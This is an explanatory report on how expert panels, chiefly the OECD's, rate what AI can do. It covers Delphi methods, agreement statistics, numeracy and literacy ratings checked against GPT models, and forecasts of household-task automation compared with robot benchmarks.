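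The right rule depends partly on why the experts disagree. The median works well if the five have the same information and one tends to exaggerate, because it limits that expert's influence. But if the expert who said 100% is the only one who has seen a robot do the task, the median and the majority largely ignore the most valuable answer. Baret and colleagues note that often only one or a few experts know about a particular AI system. No formula can distinguish these cases from the ratings alone, so it is worth collecting written explanations and letting experts exchange references before calculating an average.

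### Measuring agreement

A combined figure is more informative when it is reported with a measure of how much the experts agreed. The OECD mostly used simple measures, such as the share of experts who gave the same rating and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the ratings. In the example above, the middle half runs from 25% to 75%.

Experts will sometimes agree by luck, and other statistics correct for this. For two experts, Cohen's kappa is

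κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of tasks on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "yes". A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose two experts rate 100 tasks, each says "no" to 90 of them, and they agree on 84. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance alone, so kappa is only 0.11. If each had said "no" to 50 tasks and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68. A panel that rates many tasks far beyond current AI could therefore agree almost all the time and still have a low kappa.

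Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the disagreement among ratings of the same task and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled across tasks. It works with any number of experts and with missing answers, and it can weight disagreements by their size. In the version for numerical scales, a difference between 0% and 100% counts 16 times as much as one between 0% and 25%. Basic kappa counts both equally, so alpha suits a percentage scale better. Like kappa, alpha can be low when the ratings hardly vary from task to task.

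Kappa was generally low in the OECD's studies. This was probably not just a statistical artefact, because Baret and colleagues also found that the ratings themselves varied considerably. They suspect that experts knew their own branches of AI better than other branches and interpreted the scope of the task differently.

### Why the OECD's experts did not revise their ratings

The OECD wanted experts to share what they knew, so it modified the Delphi method. After a first survey, the experts saw the results and discussed them in a three-hour online meeting. They could then change their ratings, but none of them did.

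During the meetings, the experts often said how they would change a rating now that they understood the question better. But they had already spent a long time on the survey, and Baret and colleagues concluded that it was impractical to push them to do more. The recorded ratings therefore showed what the experts thought before the discussion, and the project team had to work out their later views from what they said.

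In 2021, experts' ratings of AI on the OECD's numeracy questions disagreed, although their written reasons and the discussion showed broad agreement. The discussion may well have been the better guide, but it lacked the anonymity that protects a Delphi study from dominant participants, and an expert who stays silent in a meeting may not agree with the group. A workable compromise might have been to ask everyone to re-rate only the most disputed questions, privately and before the meeting ended.

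### The recruitment experiment

The OECD also tested whether it could recruit a much larger panel, using science questions from PISA, its test of 15-year-olds. It approached about 170 experienced computer scientists, 119 of them recommended by the project's existing experts. It also appealed to graduate students, and 19 responded. The total of 189 counts only the students who responded, so the true number of people reached was higher.

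Forty-four of the experienced experts replied to the first email. The team randomly divided them into four groups of 11. It offered one group €800, another co-authorship of a future report, a third both, and the fourth no incentive. It offered every student €250.

The survey was completed by 33 people, 18 experienced experts and 15 students. Offering both money and co-authorship had the strongest effect on completion. More than half of those offered only money finished, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. Each group had just 11 people, so this difference amounts to a few individuals and gives only a rough idea of what works. When asked about their motives, participants most often cited interest in the assessment itself.

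Baret and colleagues stress the value of personal recommendations, because 77% of the experienced experts who replied had been recommended. But recommended experts made up 70% of those approached, and the difference in response rates between recommended and other experts was not statistically significant.

Only 11% of the experienced experts approached completed the survey. At that rate, the OECD would have to approach about 940 people to obtain 100 completed surveys, more than the several hundred suitable experts Elliott estimates there are worldwide. Even if everyone who replied had finished, it would have to approach nearly 390. People in industry were especially hard to involve because of commercial secrecy. Giving each expert fewer questions would reduce each person's work, but more experts would be needed to cover the whole test.

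The project team wanted to update its measures every two to five years. Baret and colleagues concluded that repeated large surveys would be "highly challenging, if feasible at all", and that even a small panel would cost more than the team had expected. However, the OECD's trials suggested that small and large groups give similar overall results, which fits the general advice on panel size.

### Panels and substitutes since 2025

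Questioning experts also takes a lot of time in research on AI risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol to estimate what a given benchmark score implies for real attacks. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, each expert considered ten risk factors at five levels of benchmark performance. This required 50 estimates per expert, with ranges and reasons, which the experts then revised in a second round. The process takes weeks or months of skilled people's time.

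One proposed saving is to replace the experts with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines this approach for risk estimation. It cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with human ratings and leaned towards the positive. A simulated panel has a more basic weakness when judging untested AI tasks, because its members share most of their training data and cannot draw on unpublished failures.

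Another option is to question the same people regularly, as the Forecasting Research Institute does in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that this makes it possible to follow how individuals change their minds. With a new sample each time, an apparent shift in opinion may only reflect who happened to reply.

The OECD chose a similar design for the monthly survey it proposed in 2025. It modeled the survey on the University of Chicago's Economic Experts Panel, in which economists respond to short statements about policy. The OECD planned to recruit AI experts during 2025 and, from 2026, ask them to review key statements about what AI can do. It hoped their answers would give early warning when researchers began work on capabilities that had previously been too difficult.

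Responding to a few statements a month takes far less work than rating a whole test, so this design avoids much of the burden that caused the earlier surveys to fail. But short statements leave less room to define the task, and misunderstandings about scope had been a major cause of disagreement. The Chicago panel also publishes results weighted by each economist's stated confidence. The OECD would do better not to copy this weighting, since Hanea and colleagues advise against weights based on anything except past performance.

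It is unclear whether the panel started on schedule. In early 2026, the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* named two priorities for the project that year: keeping the capability indicators up to date and linking them to job tasks and skills. It did not mention the expert panel.

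## Expert ratings of education tests, compared with AI results

The OECD's first panels judged whether AI could answer each question in tests written for people, rather than responding to short statements. Such tests come with human scores for comparison, and a researcher can later give the same questions to an AI system to see whether the experts were right.

The Survey of Adult Skills, usually called PIAAC after the programme that runs it, tests people aged 16 to 65. Its 57 literacy questions are about texts such as job postings, emails and newspaper articles. Its 56 numeracy questions cover everyday problems such as managing a budget, often with the numbers shown in tables, graphs, maps or pictures. For science, the OECD took 20 published questions from PISA, most of which are mainly text.

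Nobody had built an AI system for either test, so the experts had to imagine adapting one. According to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), the instructions allowed only techniques already covered in the literature, and at most one year and USD 1 million for development. Experts later objected that the budget was too small, and the OECD replaced it with that of a major commercial AI project.

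In 2016 the experts answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Some used "Maybe" when they did not know, and others used it as a weak "Yes", so from 2021 the OECD asked for confidence ratings instead.

| Test and date | Experts | Budget allowed | Answers | Rated performance | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIAAC literacy, May 2016 | 11 | USD 1 million | Yes, Maybe, No | 55% of questions | 14.5 to 17.3 |
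| PIAAC numeracy, May 2016 | 11 | USD 1 million | Yes, Maybe, No | About 80% of questions | 22.3 |
| PIAAC literacy, December 2021 | 11 | USD 1 million | 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, or "Don't know" | 80% of questions | 14.5 to 17.3 |
| PIAAC numeracy, December 2021 | 11 | USD 1 million | As above | 66% of questions, with the next round included | 35.1 |
| PIAAC numeracy, September 2022 | 4 | Major commercial project | As above | Included in the 66% | 24.0 |
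| PISA science, 2022, regular panel | 12 | Major commercial project | As above | Confidence of 78% on easy, 62% on medium and 56% on hard questions | 14.5 to 17.3 |
| PISA science, 2022, new recruits | 33 | Major commercial project | Any figure from 0 to 100% | Confidence of 73%, 53% and 45% | 14.5 to 17.3 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the experts' personal averages, in percentage points. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) gives a single range for all the literacy and science panels.

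The PIAAC and PISA results measure different things. For PIAAC, the OECD counted ratings of 75% and 100% as "yes" and ratings of 0% and 25% as "no", left out the rest, and calculated the share of questions with a "yes" majority. For PISA, it averaged the experts' confidence. The OECD regards only the PIAAC figures as comparable to human scores, but even that comparison is loose, because a panel that split six to five in favour of AI on every question would give AI 100%.

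### Literacy

As one would hope, the literacy ratings rose as AI advanced and were lower for questions that people find harder. The share of questions that most experts thought AI could answer rose from 55% in 2016 to 80% in 2021, while developers were introducing large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which learn from enormous amounts of text. The share was 100% for the easiest questions and about 70% for the hardest.

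An average adult would answer about 50% of the literacy questions correctly. Adults at proficiency Level 3 would answer 67% correctly, and those at Level 4 would answer 86%. Only 10% of adults in the participating OECD countries score above Level 3, so the experts in effect judged that AI could read better than most people, at least on this test.

The experts also agreed fairly well. On an average question, 78% of those who took a side were in the majority, and the majority was at least two-thirds on 48 of the 57 questions. Six experts took part in both years, and five of them gave higher ratings the second time. When only these six experts are counted, the share of questions rated solvable rose from 48% to 85%, so the change in the panel does not explain the increase. The OECD describes the rise in the six experts' individual average ratings as significant at p = 0.05, but this is the result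 of a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.10.

The experts found literacy relatively easy to rate because the questions resembled tasks that existing software could handle. AI benchmarks such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset also contained similar problems, so an expert could start from a known score. Even so, individual experts' average ratings ranged from 46% to 100%.

A plausible trend is only weak evidence that the ratings were accurate. Any expert who knew that language models had improved would have given higher ratings in 2021 than in 2016, whether the right figure was 60% or 95%.

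### Numeracy

In numeracy, the share of questions that experts thought AI could answer fell by 14 percentage points, from about 80% to 66%. The share fell by 35 points on the hardest questions, but there are only six of these, so different ratings on two of them would be enough to produce this fall. Elliott calls the numeracy results "not plausible", since there was no reason to think that AI had become worse at mathematics.

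The main problem was that the experts had different systems in mind. For example, one question shows a salesperson's mileage log and asks how much she should be reimbursed for her last trip. The answer requires multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a fixed daily amount. Some experts rated this question high because they argued that developers could train a system on enough similar tables to answer it. Others accepted that but rated it low because they doubted that one system could answer both this question and all the other numeracy questions.

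The instructions, which were to imagine a single system for each test, favoured the second group. But AI researchers usually build and test systems for one narrow type of problem, and several experts rated the questions with such systems in mind. The same ambiguity affected the literacy ratings, though it did less harm there because the questions were more alike. Some experts thought a system could find certain answers by matching the wording of the question to the text, while others assumed it would have to understand the text.

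Four of the 11 experts in the 2021 round were pessimistic about numeracy and four were optimistic. Across both rounds of the follow-up, the majority averaged 62% of those who took a side, which is about what chance would produce. If 13 people, roughly the number who took a side on a typical question, voted by tossing coins, the larger group would contain 61% of them on average. Most experts were consistently high or consistently low, so they were not voting at random. But when the two camps are nearly equal, one vote decides whether AI "can" answer a question, and the total depends on who is on the panel.

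The ratings of the six experts who took part in both years show how much one expert's change of interpretation can affect the average. Vasile Rus, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, gave AI an average of 70% in 2016 and 2% in 2021. Rus explained that the 2021 rating was for a more general system that could handle such tasks as flexibly as a person. The average of the other five experts rose from 56% to 80%, while the average of all six rose only from 58% to 67%.

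Changes in the panel also contributed to the fall. The two most optimistic members of the 2016 numeracy panel did not return, and two of the five newcomers in 2021 gave ratings as low as Rus's or lower. A majority vote among only the six who stayed would have shown an improvement at every difficulty level except the easiest. An organisation that wants to track AI over time should therefore keep the same experts where it can, and ask them whether they still understand the question the same way.

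The experts' stated confidence did not predict any of this. In the follow-up, "Maybe" and "Don't know" made up only 12% of the numeracy answers, compared with 20% in literacy. In 2016, about half of the numeracy questions received at least three such answers, but the experts who gave a definite answer agreed more than in the follow-up. The OECD suggests that experts in 2016 were unsure but held similar views because little information was available about AI and mathematics. By 2021, more information was available, which gave experts more to disagree about.

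Some numeracy questions also tested other abilities. One asked how many bottles were in a picture of packaged bottles. Almost any adult can do this, but in the 2016 study experts gave AI its lowest rating on this question because the packaging hid many of the bottles. An assessor would be wrong to treat that rating as evidence about AI's arithmetic. Questions like this may help explain why the experts expected AI to do slightly worse on the easiest numeracy questions (67%) than on those one level up (75%).

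### The new framing

The experts described three different designs for a numeracy system. One optimistic expert proposed training a separate system for each type of question and using a classifier to send each question to the right system. An expert who gave middling ratings wanted to combine general components for language, images, analogy and problem solving. Some of those who gave low ratings had in mind a single model that would learn many tasks from text and images together, an approach that was still at an early stage.

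The OECD rewrote the exercise to make these assumptions explicit. Experts first read a description of the skill being tested, with nine example questions of varying difficulty. They then described an AI system, based on current techniques, that developers could build for the whole test, and rated whether it could answer each question. They could now also ignore trivial obstacles, such as having to click on an answer.

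Four specialists in AI and mathematics used this framing to rate the numeracy questions again in September 2022. The spread fell from 35.1 to 24.0 points, but one expert still gave very low ratings, another gave mostly high ones, and the other two were in between. Their combined result was close to that of the original 11 experts.

This time the experts agreed on what kind of system they were rating but not on when it had to work. The three who gave middle to high ratings thought the field was moving fast enough that a year of development would be enough to solve the test. The fourth rated the systems that existed at the time, which could not solve it, but agreed that they probably would within a year. The one-year allowance was originally meant to cover minor adaptation, but it led experts to make short-term forecasts when the question was about current AI. The OECD concluded that future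 instructions should use a shorter period.

It is hard to tell how much the new framing helped, because the OECD changed the experts and the instructions at the same time, and four people are too few to reliably compare levels of disagreement. The science panels also used the new framing and disagreed much less, but science questions are mostly text, and literacy panels had shown similar agreement without it. The best evidence for the framing is the participants' feedback. The experts who tried it on the science questions told the OECD that it helped them better understand what they were rating, and the four specialists found the exercise clear.

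### The comparison with GPT-3.5

In 2023 the OECD commissioned researchers to run OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PISA questions. The experts had rated 16 of the science questions, which allowed a rare direct check of their ratings. GPT-3.5 answered 12 of the 16 correctly, including all the easy ones.

Elliott concludes that the ratings "closely match" the model's performance, and the averages are close. Overall, the experts were 61% confident that AI could solve the science questions, while GPT-3.5 solved 75% of the 16 shared questions and 66% of the researchers' larger set. But 16 questions give only a rough measurement, since a score of 12 out of 16 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 50% and 90%.

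Individual questions provide a stricter test. If an average confidence above 50% counts as a prediction that GPT-3.5 would succeed, the experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions. The three they got wrong were one rated at 47%, which GPT-3.5 answered correctly, and two rated at 55% and 62%, which it answered incorrectly. Predicting success on every question would have given 12 correct predictions. Corrected for chance, the agreement between the experts' predictions and GPT-3.5's results gives a kappa of 0.45. If the experts' 13 predictions of success had been assigned to questions at random, they would have matched the results at least this well about one time in seven.

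The experts were also rating a system that a well-funded team had spent up to a year preparing for the test, whereas GPT-3.5 is a general model that nobody had prepared for PISA. If it could answer two-thirds to three-quarters of the questions, a specially prepared system should have done better, so the experts may have been too pessimistic. On the other hand, the questions came from the 2006 and 2015 editions of PISA and had been public for years, so GPT-3.5 may have seen some of them, with their answers, during training.

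It is also unclear whether the experts could have known what GPT-3.5 could do. They completed their ratings in summer and autumn 2022. Elliott dates the model's release to that autumn, but the OECD chapter that reports the comparison gives March 2022, before the survey. ChatGPT brought the model to public attention at the end of November. An expert who had already used the model would partly have been reporting what it did, which is easier than judging an untested ability.

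### Later models

GPT-4 made the science ratings out of date within months. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that in March 2023 GPT-4 answered 84% of the science questions and 85% of the reading questions, compared with 66% and 73% for GPT-3.5. Both models outperformed the average student in both subjects.

Two accounts agree that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse in mathematics than in reading and science. In the OECD's *Putting AI to the test*, GPT-3.5 answers 35% of the mathematics questions and GPT-4 answers 40%, while students average 51%. Schleicher's *ChatGPT and PISA* gives 28% and 46% for what appears to be the same comparison. The results fit the view of the experts pessimistic about numeracy, who had been thinking of a single general system. They do not refute the optimists, because neither model was a set of narrow systems trained for the test.

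Researchers have since worked on placing AI models on the same scale as students. *PISA-Bench* (2025) does this for models that process both text and images. It uses the Rasch model, in which the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *θ*)),

where *b* is the difficulty of the question and *θ* the ability of whoever answers it. The researchers take the official difficulties from PISA and look for the value of *θ* that best explains which questions the AI model got right. They found official difficulties for only some of their questions, so each model's score rests on a small sample.

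*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) also relates AI performance to human scales, using questions from the 2009 PISA survey. It keeps only the questions that people can answer without a picture, which leaves 12 in mathematics, 32 in reading and 20 in science. This allows text-only models to be tested, but it removes the graphs and images that caused much of the trouble in numeracy, so even a perfect score would not show whether AI could pass the PIAAC test.

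### Projections for 2026

The OECD also asked experts how AI would perform in 2026. Three members of the 2016 panel projected ten years ahead, although Baret and colleagues describe the period as five years. In 2021 all 11 experts projected five years ahead, a period researchers are used to considering in grant applications. In 2022 the four mathematics specialists gave a single answer for the whole numeracy test.

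| Projection for 2026 | Literacy, Level 3 | Literacy, Level 4 and above | Numeracy, Level 3 | Numeracy, Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts in 2016 | 91% | 80% | 86% | 40% |
| Eleven experts in 2021 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three experts from 2016 had been the most sceptical members of their panel about numeracy. They projected 40% for the hardest numeracy questions in 2026, which was lower than the full panel's rating of AI's abilities in 2016. The difference between the two rows of the table may therefore be due as much to the choice of experts as to five years of progress.

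A proper check of the projections would require running a current model on all 113 PIAAC questions. The OECD's 2023 comparison used PISA instead. Its reading results suggest the literacy projections were reasonable or even cautious, since GPT-4 reached 85% three years before the target date without special preparation.

For numeracy, the 2016 projection now looks far too low. GPT-6 Astra settled several of Erdős's open conjectures, so it seems very unlikely that it would fail most of a set of questions about statistics, proportions and charts that many adults can answer. The 2021 projection is much closer to the truth, though the Erdős results involve no pictures and cannot confirm that AI would get every question right. The 2021 figure of 100% means that most experts expected AI to succeed on each question, not that they were certain of a perfect score.

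The experts disagreed about AI's numeracy in 2021 but agreed in their predictions for 2026, possibly because the argument over narrow and general systems matters less over a longer period. An expert who thought that only narrow systems worked in 2021 could still expect a general one within five years, and general models that handle both text and images did arrive.

### Active research and evidence gaps

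The match with GPT-3.5 shows that a panel's average can be roughly right even when its members disagree, but it gives little reason to trust any one member. In every literacy and science panel, the experts' individual averages had a standard deviation of about 15 points or more, so a government that consulted a single expert could have received a very different answer.

The match also comes from a subject in which the experts had plenty of evidence. In 2020, researchers tested GPT-3 on 57 exams in subjects from law to anatomy, and the largest version averaged 44%. An expert rating a PISA science question could start from results like these and allow for two years of progress, which isn't possible for a task without any similar test.

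Numeracy was closer to a true evidence gap, because AI researchers had studied mathematical problems, such as proving theorems, that were unlike those in PIAAC. It was also the area where the ratings were unreliable.

That result fits poorly with Elliott's argument that experts should agree easily about tasks outside active research and disagree about tasks within it. The OECD chapter on the education tests concludes nearly the opposite, that expert judgement works better in established areas of research, because elsewhere only specialists know the relevant results. The two positions are compatible if Elliott's argument applies only to tasks far out of reach, since PIAAC numeracy was neglected rather than far out of reach. The education studies therefore show how expert ratings of neglected tasks can fail, but provide no case in which such ratings were confirmed.

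## Expert ratings of practical work and household tasks

The numeracy experts disagreed mainly about how general the imagined AI system had to be. Occupational certification exams seemed to avoid this problem. Staneva and colleagues point out that psychologists use ability tests to indicate a broader trait, whereas a weld or a manicure is useful in itself. An expert can therefore judge whether a machine could do either without deciding what else the machine should be able to do.

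### Thirteen examination tasks

The OECD took 13 tasks from German and US examinations for six occupations:

| Occupation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Metal technology specialist | Make an assembly to specification and check its dimensions; weld a joint in sheet aluminium |
| Cosmetologist | Perform chemical waving; perform a full manicure with a hand massage |
| Office management assistant | Analyse complaints data from several files; draft an e-mail to a manager about the results; create a flyer |
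| Dental assistant | Fill in a table of tooth groups; name two ways to do a sensitivity test; prepare instruments for sterilisation |
| Nurse | Transfer a stroke patient from bed to wheelchair and back |
| Technical product designer | Draw modifications to a kitchen tool; create a 3D solid model |

In July 2022, twelve experts rated their confidence that AI could carry out each task. The OECD asked them to judge whether AI could achieve the same result as a person, whatever steps it took. They could also assume that the materials had been converted into a form that suited a machine.

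The experts' mean confidence ranged from 10% to 92% across tasks. They gave notably higher ratings to the dental tasks than to tasks that require precise handwork or advanced reasoning. The most sceptical expert's average confidence over all 13 tasks was 30%, and the most optimistic expert's was 73%. The other ten experts averaged between 40% and 60%.

Kalamova counts ratings of 75% and 100% as "yes" and ratings of 0% and 25% as "no", and calls it a "full consensus" when at least seven of the 12 experts gave the same answer. By this definition, the experts reached full consensus on nine of the 13 tasks, judging four feasible and five not. This is only modest evidence of agreement, because the other five experts may all have given the opposite answer. If all 12 had chosen between "yes" and "no" by coin toss, they would have reached full consensus on about ten tasks. If each had instead picked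 one of the five percentages at random, including the 50% for "Maybe", they would have reached it on about four.

The experts agreed about the tasks with mean ratings of 10% and 92%, as Elliott's three-phase argument predicts, but a percentage scale alone produces agreement near its ends because ratings there have less room to differ.

The four disputed tasks (the 3D model, the aluminium weld, the manicure and one of the German office tasks) offer a better test. If the experts disagreed because these tasks were close to the limit of what AI could do, machines should have become able to do them sooner than the five tasks that most experts ruled out. But at least one dispute had a simpler cause. The description of the 3D model did not specify the object, so one expert could picture a cup and another a car.

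### Short descriptions, unfamiliar jobs and imagined robots

Most tasks with short descriptions received higher ratings than those with long ones. The experts were 19% confident that AI could perform chemical waving, which came with thorough instructions, and 35% confident about the manicure, which had a brief description. Kalamova suggests that a short description may hide the difficult parts of a task, and that the tasks with short descriptions may also have been easier. Both explanations are plausible here, because chemical waving involves winding flexible hair around rods on a person's head.

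The OECD could not separate these explanations, because every expert saw the same version of each task. A simple experiment could do so by giving half of a panel the short description of a task and the other half the long one. The result would matter for any survey that describes each task in a single line.

Many experts did not know the jobs, so longer descriptions would not have solved every problem. Even some of the roboticists had trouble matching the demands of metalwork and cosmetology to existing robots. Others noted that the instructions for chemical waving left out hair type, which affects how long the product has to stay on.

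Two people may account for much of the higher average among the four roboticists. The most optimistic member of the panel, Guillaume Avrin, was a roboticist, and the most sceptical, José Hernández-Orallo, was not. If the other ten had all averaged 50%, the roboticists' average would still have been about 8 points higher than that of the rest of the panel.

The experts also said which steps of each task AI could carry out independently. The roboticists thought AI could handle much of the physical work in metal technology and product design. Both groups doubted that it could do the physical side of nursing or chemical waving, but thought it could do the physical side of a manicure. Their confidence that AI could do the whole manicure was 35%. These two ratings are compatible because, as several experts pointed out, errors in one step carry over into the next, so AI could be able to do each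 step but probably not all of them in a row.

Finally, the OECD did not tell the experts what robot hardware to assume, so some thought of general-purpose robots and others of specialised ones. For filing a customer's nails, an expert who imagined a humanoid robot holding a nail file would reasonably give a lower rating than one who imagined a box with a slot for the customer's hand. The experts also pictured different settings, and they considered the same physical action much easier in a factory than in a home.

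### Rating capabilities instead of whole tasks

In September 2022 the OECD tried to make the judgements less dependent on such details. It asked experts about nine of the 13 tasks again, this time with videos, and had them rate the capabilities each task required. The OECD took 18 capabilities from a 2017 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, and selected the few most relevant to each task. For each capability, the experts chose from three levels, from basic to human-like, to rate AI's current level and the level a person would need for the task.

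Kalamova then calculated the share of a task's capabilities in which AI met the human requirement, and averaged this share across the experts. The calculation treats all capabilities as equally important. If a robot had five of the six capabilities needed to transfer a patient but could not lift, it would score 83% despite being unable to do the task. The certification proposal *CRAB-H* instead requires a robot to pass on every critical capability, so excellent navigation cannot make up for poor fall detection.

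Kalamova's account is also unclear about how a rating was scored when AI's level equalled the required one. Kalamova describes the measure as counting capabilities in which AI equals or exceeds the requirement, but also writes that an expert's rating scored a point when AI was "superior". With only three levels, ties must have been common, so the way they were scored could change the results considerably.

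The experts found the scales confusing. The example for basic "natural language generation" was the results of a web crawl, which they thought belonged under information retrieval. The lowest levels of "sensory perception" and "social and emotional sensing" had the same examples: object detection, light status and temperature. The scale referred to quartiles of human performance in a way that did not match its "human-level" benchmark, and few levels had a concrete example such as picking up an egg.

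Some experts were also unsure whether to judge AI's ability in general or its ability on the specific task. Others noticed that they expected more social skill from a person than from a machine doing the same job, so they were comparing AI against a higher requirement. Many experts answered "Don't know" about AI's current level.

Only some tasks scored similarly in this study and the July one. The experts rated AI closest to job requirements in understanding language, recognising known patterns and moving around, and furthest from them in social and emotional abilities. They recommended at least five levels per capability, each with real examples, and advised against using the word "human" in the labels. The OECD adopted the idea of concrete examples when it developed its later capability scales.

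### Housework and care at home

The home is the kind of setting the OECD's experts considered difficult for robots. In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked 65 experts from the UK and Japan how much household work could be automated. They approached 285 people in universities, corporate research and business, and tried to recruit similar numbers of men and women. The survey ran from September 2020 to June 2021.

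They used the Delphi method. Ten of the experts first helped refine a list of 17 tasks. All 65 then estimated by what percentage AI could cut the time people currently spend on each task, in five years and in ten. Those with the highest and lowest estimates explained their reasons, and 57 of the 65 changed at least one estimate after seeing these explanations and the group's results. The typical standard deviation of the ten-year estimates fell from 28 to 24 percentage points.

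| Task | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Standard deviation, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% | 23 |
| Using services | 37% | 52% | 20 |
| Other shopping | 39% | 50% | 23 |
| Dish washing | 33% | 47% | 26 |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% | 23 |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% | 23 |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% | 26 |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% | 24 |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% | 22 |
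| Gardening | 27% | 40% | 22 |
| Household and car maintenance | 25% | 36% | 22 |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% | 18 |
| Pet care | 21% | 32% | 19 |
| Making and mending clothes | 22% | 29% | 25 |
| Escorting a child | 14% | 24% | 15 |
| Interacting with a child | 15% | 22% | 18 |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% | 13 |

On average, the experts expected AI to be able to save 27% of the time spent on household tasks within five years and 39% within ten. The ten-year average was 44% for housework and 28% for care.

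These figures provide another check of whether experts agree more about tasks far from automation. The spread was smallest for physical childcare, which also had the lowest mean. The low mean partly explains the small spread, because the largest possible standard deviation for answers between 0% and 100% with mean *m* is √(*m*(100 − *m*)). The spread was 32% of that maximum for physical childcare and 53% for dish washing, so the experts agreed more about childcare even after this correction. But the figure was 55% for making and mending clothes and 37% for caring for an adult, although the experts thought the clothing task was harder to automate. The experts therefore agreed more about care than about housework, but not more about every task with a low estimate.

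Lehdonvirta and colleagues had told the experts to consider only technical feasibility, but the experts' explanations for their low estimates for care were mostly about whether society would accept automated care, how it would affect the child's development, and privacy. Some argued that feasibility cannot be judged separately from such concerns, because companies develop only what they expect people to buy. The experts' agreement about childcare may therefore reflect shared values as much as shared knowledge of robots.

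### Differences by country and gender

The experts' answers varied with where they lived and, within each country, with their gender:

| Group | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Women, UK | 28.1% | 38.0% |
| Men, UK | 34.1% | 45.6% |
| Women, Japan | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| Men, Japan | 22.2% | 35.3% |

The UK experts' average estimate was 32% for five years and 42% for ten, compared with 24% and 36% in Japan. Lehdonvirta and colleagues tentatively connect the difference to public debate, since people in the UK associate technology with replacing workers more than people in Japan do.

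They also propose an explanation for the low estimates of Japanese men. Working-age men in Japan spend only 18% as much time on domestic work as women do, compared with 56% in the UK, so they may see little demand for automating it. In their comments, Japanese men mentioned low demand and high costs. But their average ten-year estimate was only about 2 points below that of Japanese women, a small difference given how much individual answers varied. British men stood out more at ten years, with an average more than 7 points above that of any other group.

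Estimates also varied by profession. The ten-year average was 35% among experts in corporate research and development, 40% among academics and 42% among people in business. Most academics' estimates were below 40%, but a minority were above 90%.

The differences suggest that an expert's background affects the answer, although the sample was not random and other factors, such as age, could explain some of the differences. Individual experts differed much more. The most pessimistic expected AI to save 9% of the time within ten years, and the most optimistic 72%. Balancing the backgrounds on a panel guards against one known source of bias, but the estimate will still depend heavily on which individuals take part.

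### Household robots and the five-year forecasts

The five-year forecasts came due between September 2025 and June 2026. By then, AI had been tested directly on many household tasks, mostly in simulation. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest, AI controls a robot through long chores in simulated homes. The 2025 contest had 50 tasks. The system in *Openpi Comet* (2025) completed 22 of them and scored 0.25 overall on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partial success. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes the runner-up, which fully succeeded in 41.2% of its attempts and scored 0.615.

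These scores are hard to compare because the tasks changed. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes the ninth-placed system, gives a better indication of progress. On the original 50 tasks, the score rose from 0.260 to 0.371 in a year, even though the robot had 25% less time. The system's main control model still scored zero on eight of the 100 tasks.

Whether AI "can" do these chores depends on how often it has to succeed. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) completed 88 of the 100 tasks at least once in ten attempts on the public test homes, but succeeded in 45.4% of all attempts. In the official test on private cases, its success rate was 32.0%. An expert who needs to see one success would therefore say AI can do most of these tasks, including many that an expert who wants a dependable household robot would say it can't.

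Success also varies widely between chores that sound similar. In a different simulated kitchen, the model described in *ZimaBlue* (2026) scrubbed a cutting board in 90% of attempts and loaded a dishwasher in 54%, but prepared coffee in only 22% and packed identical lunches in 6%. Physical robots do well on some chores that developers have trained them to do. *RxBrain* (2026) reports success rates of 97% for setting a table, 95% for folding and storing glasses, and 68% for picking up trash, with 100 trials of each task.

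None of these tests measures how much time people would save, which is what Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked about. Suppose a chore takes a person 20 minutes, checking the robot's work takes 5, and the person has to do the whole chore whenever the robot fails. With a success rate of 41%, the person spends 5 + 0.59 × 20 = 16.8 minutes on average, a saving of only 16%. With a success rate of 90%, the saving is 65%. The savings would be smaller if the robot also broke dishes when it failed.

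Most of these success rates do not measure safety, which is also a requirement. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests robot models on 91 hazardous household scenes, because a model may recognise a hazard and still fail to avoid it while acting.

The forecasts for the physical chores, mostly between 20% and 35% within five years, could be roughly right if they describe the best systems in favourable conditions. They look too high for tasks such as cooking and dish washing if they are estimates of the time a robot could save in an ordinary home. To check them properly, researchers would need to record how long people spend on chores with and without a robot.

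### Three examination tasks in 2026

Automated manicures, once a disputed task, are now a commercial service, but the service would not yet pass the examination. The Boston company 10Beauty has built a machine that holds the customer's hand in a box, scans the nails with cameras and treats them with a robotic arm. According to Premium Beauty News, it removes old polish, shapes the nails, cares for the cuticles, and applies and dries the new polish. These steps do not include the hand massage that is part of the examination.

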